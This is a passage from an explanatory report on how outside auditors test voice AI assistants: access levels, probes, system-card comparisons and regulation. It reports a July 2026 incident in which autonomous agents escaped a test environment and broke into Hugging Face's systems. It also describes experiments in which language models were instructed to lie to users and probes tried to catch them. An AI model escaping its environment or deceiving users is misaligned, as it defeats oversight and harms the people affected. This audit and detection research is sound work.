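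A developer could also give the auditor a different version of the model or stricter filters than customers will get. This may happen without intent to deceive, since the ChatGPT and API versions of GPT-Live-1.1 reportedly differed in safety despite sharing a name. Outputs from one system cannot show how another behaves, so no number of queries before release can reveal the substitution. After release, the auditor can replay some of the recordings through an ordinary customer account. If the failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, the two systems probably differ, but the auditor will need the developer's records to find out when they diverged.

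## What would further access add?

An auditor who cannot tell whether the model or a filter refused a child's question could find out by reading the filter's log. Researchers disagree about how much such access an audit needs, and developers have reasons to withhold it.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient partly because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. The auditor has to guess which to test, and the audit's result depends on those guesses. A bad answer also reveals little about its cause, so the developer may just train the model on the examples that failed.

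They also point out that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. Some testers develop an attack using the weights of an open model and then try it on the closed one. Others send many queries to estimate gradients that the developer could provide directly. Gradient methods work especially well on images because pixel values, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. Audio is probably closer to images, since the samples in a waveform can also change by tiny amounts. Chen and colleagues used the models' parameters to attack 13 audio-language models and achieved high success rates, which fits this expectation.

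Casper and colleagues worry that a weak audit can give regulators and the public unjustified confidence in a system. If black-box audits become the usual practice, regulators may adopt them as the standard.

Cen and Alur argue that an auditor who studies only the training data or method cannot work out how the finished model behaves, because the same data or method can produce many different models. A developer could train two assistants on the same recordings and find that only one warns children. Querying the trained model gives direct evidence of what it does, including in situations that have not arisen yet. Cen and Alur therefore consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit, and compare this kind of testing to crash-testing a car.

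Neither side claims that one kind of access is enough for an audit. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always enough, because it cannot show what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful.

Cen and Alur overstate one advantage of black-box audits when they write that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This is true only if the auditor queries the same system that customers will use, and queries alone cannot confirm that before release. They later list manipulation by developers as a problem for future work.

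To decide when an auditor needs more access, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Let $g(f)$ be the amount by which model $f$ exceeds an agreed limit, so that the model complies if $g(f) \le 0$. The auditor can start by presuming either compliance or non-compliance:

$$H_0: g(f) \le 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad H_0: g(f) > 0.$$

Suppose an assistant may give instructions without a warning to at most 1% of children. An auditor who presumes compliance has to find evidence against it, and the developer gains nothing by offering more access. If the auditor instead presumes non-compliance, the developer has to show that the assistant meets the limit. By the rule of three, about 300 independent recordings with no faults would be enough. But no number of queries to the original model could show that the assistant will still warn children after customers fine-tune it, so the developer would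 have to let the auditor fine-tune it or drop that claim.

### Why developers hold back

Developers' case against further access rests partly on trade secrets. According to Cen and Alur, the training procedure is arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that an evaluator could work out details of a model's size and design even from its output probabilities.

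Further access also carries security risks. An auditor who studies the filters will learn what gets past them, and a leak of those findings would help attackers. An auditor who works for several companies might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Audio models add a privacy concern, because their training data may contain the voices of people who never agreed to let an outsider listen.

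Casper and colleagues reply that safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks to a level developers already accept. Employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to recruit one another's researchers. Developers may also refuse because a deeper audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management, and perhaps lead to legal liability.

Source code alone does not determine how a trained model behaves, but this is no argument against giving an auditor filter logs or internal signals as well as queries. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, though Google had a point about source code by itself.

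### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into what the auditor can do with the model, what the developer tells the auditor about it, and how long the auditor has. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they match to standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
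|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, versions from earlier in training, hidden reasoning, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | Output probabilities, control of sampling, filter responses, fine-tuning on the auditor's data | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines, direct tests of the filters |
| Information | System prompt, tools, outline of the training data, design and performance of the safeguards | Sampling settings, tool configurations, methods of internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
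| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A model with much greater capabilities | A release decision that depends on the audit |

AL1, the lowest access level, includes much more than ARENA's threat model, although Charnock and colleagues describe it as black-box access with minimal information. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs does not have AL1 access.

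The levels are also less distinct than their descriptions suggest. AL2 is described as providing "substantial information" but adds nothing about training data or safeguards, and its minimum time is the same as AL1's. Charnock and colleagues class input embeddings as grey-box access but don't list them under AL2. An auditor of an audio model would look for signs of a child's voice in these embeddings, so the auditor should ask for them by name and not just request a level.

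Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities and do not discuss audio. The next table applies their categories to a voice assistant.

| Grant | Level | Fault or ambiguity it addresses | Risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | AL2 | Small shifts towards or away from a warning, which the written answers hide | Outsiders could work out the model's size and design |
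| Audio embeddings | Grey-box, but not listed under AL2 | Whether the encoder lost the child's voice or the language model ignored it | Outsiders could reconstruct part of the model |
| Filter logs | AL2 | Whether the model or a filter refused | A leak would show attackers what the filters miss |
| A version without safeguards | AL1 | What happens if the safeguards fail | Somebody could use it to do harm |
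| Fine-tuning | AL2 | Abilities that no prompt brings out, such as naming speakers | Methods for removing safeguards could leak |
| Training-data records | Outline at AL1, detail at AL3 | Whether the model heard enough children, accents or telephone calls, and whether anyone tampered with the recordings | Competitors could copy the developer's methods, and the people recorded could lose privacy |

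### Probabilities and embeddings

Output probabilities can save an auditor a lot of queries. Suppose an auditor asks 200 different yes-or-no questions in a child's voice, such as whether it is safe to change the bulb alone. The target has a 30% chance of saying yes on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between questions. If the auditor sees one answer to each question, the standard error of the average is

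$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}.$$

If the auditor can read the probability of "yes" directly, the standard error is

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}.$$

An auditor would need about 1,050 questions to reach the same precision from single answers. The reduction in questions is smaller for free conversation, because a model can phrase a warning in many ways and no single probability covers them all.

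Embeddings help an auditor locate a fault. If a simple classifier can identify child speakers from the audio embeddings, the encoder kept the cue, and the developer should work on how the language model uses it. If several kinds of classifier all fail, the encoder has probably lost the cue, and training only the language model is unlikely to help. To test whether the model uses a cue, the auditor must also be able to change the internal signals, as Billa did by erasing pitch and energy. Charnock and colleagues reserve that access for AL3.

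### Testing with the safeguards off

Without a filter log, the auditor could still separate the model's refusals from the filter's by sending the same requests to a version with the filter switched off and counting the refusals that remain. The log is more useful for repairs, because it shows which filter acted on each recording.

Switching off the filters leaves the model's own refusal training in place. Charnock and colleagues therefore also include at AL1 a "helpful-only" model, one the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. An auditor could use it to test whether the model can do tasks it would normally refuse. The Princeton researchers needed carefully chosen system prompts to get GPT-4o to name public figures from their voices, but a helpful-only version would probably have answered a plain question.

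Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need helpful-only versions of a model to estimate the worst that could happen if the safeguards fail. A developer that publishes results only with the safeguards on may make its system look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak. But a helpful-only model has different weights from the product, so its failure rate does not measure how often customers will encounter faults. The auditor should report the results for the two models separately.

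### Fine-tuning and training records

Fine-tuning is another way to look for hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. An auditor could run a similar test on a voice model by fine-tuning it on a few labelled recordings and checking whether it starts to identify other speakers. Casper and colleagues say that finding suitable fine-tuning settings can take weeks or months, so the auditor would also need the developer's code and advice.

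Training records can point to faults that the auditor would not have thought to test for. If the records show almost no children's speech from telephone lines, for example, the auditor can test that combination first. Casper and colleagues describe how audits of widely used image and text datasets found child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Records might also show that a supplier added many recordings of one named person, a possible sign of a backdoor.

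Records of what the developer rewarded in training can be just as useful. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emotional reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. Its data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An earlier audit of the ranking objective might have led the company to question that weighting. An auditor of a voice assistant might similarly check whether the developer rewarded quick, confident answers more than warnings. The auditor could use the records only to decide what to test, and would still need to query the assistant to find out whether it fails.

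### Can more queries replace deeper access?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far queries and computing power can make up for limited access. They trained a neural network, called a probe, to carry out each of three audit tasks. They varied how much of the target model's inner workings the probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was.

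At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the target's answer. The next level gave it the numerical score or word probabilities behind the answer, and further levels gave it the target's hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output. The researchers could run this experiment only because they had full access to every target and knew the right answers. Their results are lower bounds because another method might do better with the same resources.

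#### Measuring unfair treatment

In the fairness task, the probe estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups. If $f(x)$ is the prediction for person $x$ and $A$ is that person's group, the gap is

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0]\,\right|.$$

The targets were 1,650 small classifiers trained to have gaps of many different sizes. For the larger probes, using more queries (between 4 and 100) reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs that a black-box auditor can already see.

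The probe was trained on 1,155 similar classifiers with known gaps, an advantage a real auditor would lack because nobody has a collection like that for commercial voice models. The exact errors therefore matter less than the finding that extra queries helped more than extra access.

#### Detecting substituted answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer returned the classifier's response to a different input. In a voice audit, this would be like an auditor playing a child's question and receiving the warning that the model had given to another recording.

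Goyal and colleagues scored this task by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As in *EvalDetectBench*, AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random pair correctly, which here means rating a substituted response as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For example, suppose a detector gives three substituted responses suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones 0.5 and 0.2. The substituted response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

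With only the classifier's predictions, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. The researchers had chosen each substitute to look plausible, so the probe could have detected it only by learning to predict the target's answers. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the numerical score added 0.08 to AUROC and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, which is closest to the input, added another 0.05.

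Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so deeper access made detection possible but unreliable. The internal signals in this test were also genuine, though they came from the wrong input. A developer might instead forge signals to match the auditor's query, although Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers would be harder than changing one answer.

#### Detecting lies

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt instructed each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

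| What the probe could see | Transcripts for training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| One hidden layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |

One hidden layer was thus worth slightly more than 30 times as many transcripts. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. Mistral, however, kept gaining from further layers, and its extra transcripts could make up for missing layers.

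With full access and the most training data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie a probe had trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing (0.49 and 0.47) on lies where a model under pressure to avoid harm chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. More training data often made performance on new kinds of lie worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effect of being told to lie, rather than lying itself.

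A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, that the detector's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and that the auditor accepts false alarms on 10% of honest replies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 would catch about 76 lies and wrongly flag 990 honest replies. At an AUROC of 0.67, it would catch about 25 lies with the same number of false alarms.

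#### What follows for audio

None of these experiments used sound. The small classifiers took five numbers as input, and the language models worked with text, so applying the results to audio is an inference. An auditor comparing refusal rates between accents would probably gain more from recruiting extra speakers than from seeing the embeddings, but one who suspects that answers don't correspond to the recordings would probably need internal signals. A detector trained to flag when a model conceals a speaker's age might fail when the model conceals something else.

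Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another, and give backdoors as an example of a fault that is hard to find from outputs even with the full training data. They do suggest that output probabilities can partly make up for a short audit, because the auditor then needs fewer samples. Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes trade access for data or computing power, but this depends on the task. In their results, no number of queries helped to detect substituted answers from predictions alone.

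### Access without a copy of the weights

A developer can provide much of this access while keeping the weights on its own servers. Output probabilities, filter responses and a version of the model with the filters off require only extra settings in the interface the auditor already uses, but deeper access requires more safeguards.

With a restricted interface, the auditor submits an analysis, and the developer's server runs it on the model and returns only the results. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which the auditor first develops the tests with complete access to a mock model and mock data. For a voice assistant, the auditor could write a classifier for children's voices on a mock speech model, then submit it to run on the real one. The developer would still have to check what the results reveal. A table of the classifier's accuracy at each layer discloses little, but someone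 might be able to reconstruct the weights from the products of weights and activations. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

Auditors can also work at the developer's premises, where they can use the model more freely and listen to training recordings without taking copies away. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in merger negotiations, where companies put sensitive files in a "clean room" and let in only people who have no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. The developer can also give auditors monitored computers and accounts that expire, and use a contract to make the auditors liable for leaks.

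These measures protect the developer from the auditor, but the auditor also needs protection, because a developer that observes the tests can train the model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests.

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer's hardware that runs a program without letting the machine's owner see the data inside. It could keep the auditor's recordings secret from the developer and the weights secret from the auditor. The non-profit OpenMined has tested software for this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips, but Brundage and colleagues report that the tests covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues write that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

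Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that an answer came from the agreed model and the auditor's own recording. This would address the substitution that Goyal and colleagues' probes could not detect from predictions. Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy tools probably have to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models.

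## What access do outside auditors get in practice?

Developers usually describe their safety testing in a system card or model card, a document they publish with a new model. Of the four cards compared here, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has the fullest account of outside audio testing. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers newer voice models and is much shorter. Google DeepMind's two cards are *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), which covers a conversational voice model, and *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), which covers translation and transcription models.

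| | GPT-4o | GPT-Live-1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Gemini 3.5 Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of card | August 2024 | July 2026 | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Who tested the audio for safety | OpenAI and more than 100 outsiders | OpenAI and an unstated number of outsiders | Internal teams; no outsider named | Internal teams; no outsider named |
| Before release? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| For how long? | Early March to late June 2024 | Three rounds, without dates | Not stated | Not stated |
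| Safeguards on? | Varied by phase | Off for red teaming, not stated for the scored tests | Not stated | Not stated |
| Speech or text? | Speech, mostly synthetic in the scored tests | Speech, but unclear for one scored test | Not stated | Not stated |

### GPT-4o in 2024

The outside testers of GPT-4o spoke 45 languages between them and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They worked in four phases. In the first, ten people sent single requests to an unfinished model. In the second, 30 people tested a version with early safeguards, and in the third, 65 tested later versions with better safeguards. In the last phase, 65 testers held live conversations with nearly final models through the iPhone app, much as a customer would. OpenAI does not say how long each tester had.

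During testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice in its answers. OpenAI added a classifier that ends the conversation when the model's voice drifts from the approved one. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct.

That second figure depends on how common deviations were in the test. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the test conversations contained one. The classifier would then have wrongly interrupted about 4% of the normal conversations. If one in 1,000 real conversations contained a deviation, the same classifier would interrupt about 42 normal conversations for each one it correctly interrupted.

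For its scored safety tests, OpenAI converted existing text tests into synthetic speech and usually judged only the words of the reply. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 95% of the text tests and 93% of the spoken ones. OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic speech may not represent background noise, overlapping voices or varied intonation. It also reports anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions made the model less safe, and the scored tests left out some of these conditions.

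OpenAI reports that the released model refused to identify a speaker in 98% of the cases where it should have. The Princeton researchers used their own system prompts and got far fewer refusals. Both results may be accurate, since the prompts and recordings differed, and perhaps the model version did too. Testers with only the phone app could not have set the system prompt.

The two sources also seem to disagree about fairness, but they measured different things. OpenAI compared the model's refusals and compliance across 27 varied English voices and three of its own, and found no overall difference. The Princeton team found different promotion advice for male and female voices. A model can refuse everyone equally often and still give them different advice, so OpenAI's test could not have detected this difference.

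OpenAI also named two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, that tested GPT-4o for dangerous abilities. METR gave it 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and Apollo used 14 tasks to study whether it could reason about itself and others. Both tested the model after OpenAI had released the version that answered only in text, and OpenAI notes that the third-party assessments focused on text and vision. The outsiders who tested the voice were therefore individual red teamers working with OpenAI, and neither organisation checked it independently.

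OpenAI tracked four dangerous capabilities at the time and tested only one of them, persuasion, in speech. Its study surveyed more than 3,800 people about political preferences. Conversations with the voice model shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person, and OpenAI rated the risk low.

### GPT-Live-1 in 2026

OpenAI started red teaming GPT-Live-1 before giving it any safety training, then ran two more rounds as it improved the safeguards. The testers worked without the filters around the model. Outside auditors rarely get to test a model before safety training or with its filters off, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the external testers had both kinds of access.

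The topics included speaker identification, emotional reliance, distorted audio and "child-coded voice". The last could mean a user who sounds like a child or a model that speaks like one. OpenAI gives no result for it, so a reader cannot tell how the model treats a child. OpenAI concludes that the follow-up rounds showed its fixes were robust, but it publishes no failure counts from any round.

The scored tests are more informative. One set used real conversations that users had agreed to share, and the other used synthetic speech designed to probe difficult cases. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, with higher scores indicating safer behavior.

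| Category | Real prompts, predecessor | Real prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, predecessor | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

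The new model did better in every category on synthetic prompts, but on real ones it did not improve on mental health and scored lower on emotional reliance. OpenAI explains that the real conversations often have longer histories, and that users sometimes keep steering the model towards an unsafe answer. Before release, an outside auditor normally has only synthetic prompts. The developer has recordings from the previous product, and an auditor could ask to test the model on a sample of them on the developer's servers, if the users' consent covers that.

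OpenAI's choice of real prompts favours the new model, because it built each category around cases in which the old models had not yet given ideal answers. If two assistants each fail 10 of 100 questions, with no failures in common, a test made of the first assistant's failures would score it 0% and the second 100%, although neither is better overall. OpenAI states that these scores do not reflect how often failures occur in real use. The selection also makes them a weak measure of how much the new model has improved.

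OpenAI calls the fall in the emotional reliance score statistically insignificant but gives no sample size. If the scores are shares of safe answers and the two sets of answers are independent, a fall from 0.88 to 0.82 would be significant at the usual 5% level with about 270 or more prompts per model. The test was probably smaller than that, so it could easily have missed a real decline of six points.

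It is also unclear whether the model received the real recordings or only their transcripts. OpenAI writes that it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and then evaluated it. If the model received only the transcripts, the test could not reveal a fault that depends on how old or distressed a user sounds. OpenAI states that it used speech as the input for the synthetic prompts.

The scores apply to GPT-Live-1 when it passes harder work to OpenAI's other models, as it did at launch in ChatGPT. So they may not hold for a business that chooses a different backend.

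### Google's voice models

Google DeepMind says it developed Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with its internal safety and responsibility teams, which helped run automated tests, human evaluations and red teaming. It names no outside safety tester and publishes no safety scores for the model. For risks, mitigations and known limitations, it refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the general model that the voice model is based on.

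Outside organizations measured the voice model's capabilities. Artificial Analysis ran Big Bench Audio, which tests reasoning about spoken questions, and Scale AI ran Audio MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations. The model scored 95.9% on Big Bench Audio when set to think at length and 70.5% when set to think as little as possible. This 25-point gap suggests that the setting could affect safety too, but readers have no safety scores that compare the two settings. A developer who wants fast replies might well choose the lower one.

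Google inferred that the model was unlikely to reach its thresholds for severe risks because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model, had not reached them in tests. This inference is reasonable for abilities such as helping with a cyberattack, where a weaker related model is unlikely to do better, but not for faults specific to sound. Even if a text model is better at everything Google measured, its results provide no evidence about whether a voice model identifies speakers or ignores a child's age.

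The card for Gemini 3.5 Audio takes the same approach and adds limitations specific to speech. Google DeepMind warns that the translation model may change voice after a long pause, or keep using one speaker's voice when several people talk quickly. It also reports trouble detecting the language of people with non-native accents. An auditor could turn each warning into a test, but Google DeepMind does not say how often these failures occur or who discovered them.

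Both companies have since released newer voice models, so disclosure may have changed since the summer. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a system card for GPT-Live-1.1. Google launched Gemini 3.8 Live on 15 September 2026 (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*), and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 24 September as the latest update of the corresponding card.

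### Access to other frontier models

Auditors of voice models face the same limits as auditors of other AI systems. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments of leading AI systems rely on public information and products that anyone can use. Public information rarely reveals the exact test conditions, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

Outside auditors who get access before release often have little time. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators still receive days rather than weeks, citing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate. Charnock and colleagues do see some improvement, since recent evaluators have had longer periods and access to models' written reasoning.

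A few days may be enough to query a voice model. At half a minute per conversation, 8,000 recorded questions would take under three hours with 25 simultaneous sessions. Checking the answers takes much longer. One person would need about 67 hours just to listen to 8,000 replies of 30 seconds each. An auditor who expects a short access period can prepare the recordings and test the judge beforehand, but can label the model's answers only after collecting them.

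Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system's properties. At the highest level, they can rule out significant deception by the company. The first level matches the best current practice, and the researchers recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

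On this scale, even the best audit of a voice assistant today would require trusting the developer on some points, such as whether customers will get the version the auditor tested.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The investigation shows what access an outsider could get even after a serious failure, though the incident involved hacking rather than speech.

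According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Goyal and colleagues cite another source for these conditions.

Without the model, the investigators could not rerun the situation to find out how often the agents would attack again. Investigators of a voice assistant might similarly have a recording of a child who got dangerous advice, but no way to replay it to the model 100 times. The investigators would also be unable to follow up an unexpected discovery that fell outside the agreed questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as issues emerge, and to choose their own criteria instead of confirming the company's.

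OpenAI had legitimate reasons to remove some material, such as details that could help another attacker. But a right to remove anything non-public is much broader, since it would presumably cover most of what the investigators learned on site. Readers would then struggle to tell whether material was removed to protect security or the company's reputation. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version while giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. That would at least let someone who had not made the redactions check them.

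### What the rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative processes. The code does not define which kinds of access each phrase covers.

If "best practice" means what developers commonly do, a few days of queries might be enough, because that is what evaluators often get. Charnock and colleagues interpret it more strictly and match it to an access level, AL1, that calls for at least 20 business days. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had far less. But their access levels are a proposal and don't bind developers.

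AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, sets minimum operating conditions, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This wording ties the access to the question being tested, which could help the auditor of a voice model. For example, an auditor who can send only text does not have sufficient access to test whether an assistant responds safely to children. Testing whether the assistant's filters work on the telephone arguably requires a telephone line too. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the EU code describes concretely when an evaluator needs each kind of access.

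The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made voluntarily in 2024, also include external evaluations, and companies often arrange assessments that no law requires. When an assessment is voluntary, the developer can decide how much to show the auditor.

Goyal and colleagues see momentum towards mandatory audits and related assessments in the United States, citing laws in New York City and California and proposed federal legislation that would require audits of frontier companies. Existing reporting duties can still exclude serious events. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines these narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach did not trigger a mandatory report.

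Many voice faults would probably also fall outside that definition. An assistant that identified strangers by their voices, or gave worse advice to people with a particular accent, could harm thousands of users without causing an injury that anyone could trace to it. An auditor who found such a fault might have to rely on a contract, a privacy law or a discrimination law to get the developer to act.

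### Embedded evaluators

Companies can also give outsiders more access by placing them inside the company for a longer period. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. In November, Goyal and colleagues still described embedded evaluation as an idea under discussion. The arrangements they describe range from a few embedded evaluators with extensive access to many outside auditors with more independence and less access.

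In a voice audit, an evaluator embedded at the developer could compare the release version with the one outsiders tested, look up which filter stopped a reply, and learn about a change to the audio encoder on the day it happened. A black-box auditor might never discover any of this. If an incident occurred, the embedded evaluator would also not have to negotiate access before investigating.

The main objection to embedding evaluators is that they depend on the company for access and, under some contracts, for permission to publish. Evaluators who expect to be shut out after a critical report may become cautious without being asked. Working beside the developers every day could have a similar effect. Defenders can reply that an independent auditor who sees almost nothing poses little threat to the company.

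Brundage and colleagues suggest protections that would apply to both arrangements. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Paying auditors in other ways could make them less dependent on the company they assess. The researchers also want a non-profit body, with government-approved standards, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

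An audit contract could let the company correct factual errors in a draft report without controlling its conclusions. In a voice audit, for example, the company could point out that the auditor had used an outdated version of the model, but could not insist on removing the failure rate for children. The contract would also have to say who decides whether a disputed objection is a correction or an attempt to suppress a finding.

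The work could also be divided between embedded evaluators, who would confirm the version, safeguards and records, and outside auditors, who would recruit speakers and test the assistant through an ordinary interface. The outside auditors would need little confidential information, so the company would have fewer grounds for restricting what they publish. But they would have to rely on the embedded evaluators to tell them which system they were testing, and readers would need to know who chose and paid both groups.
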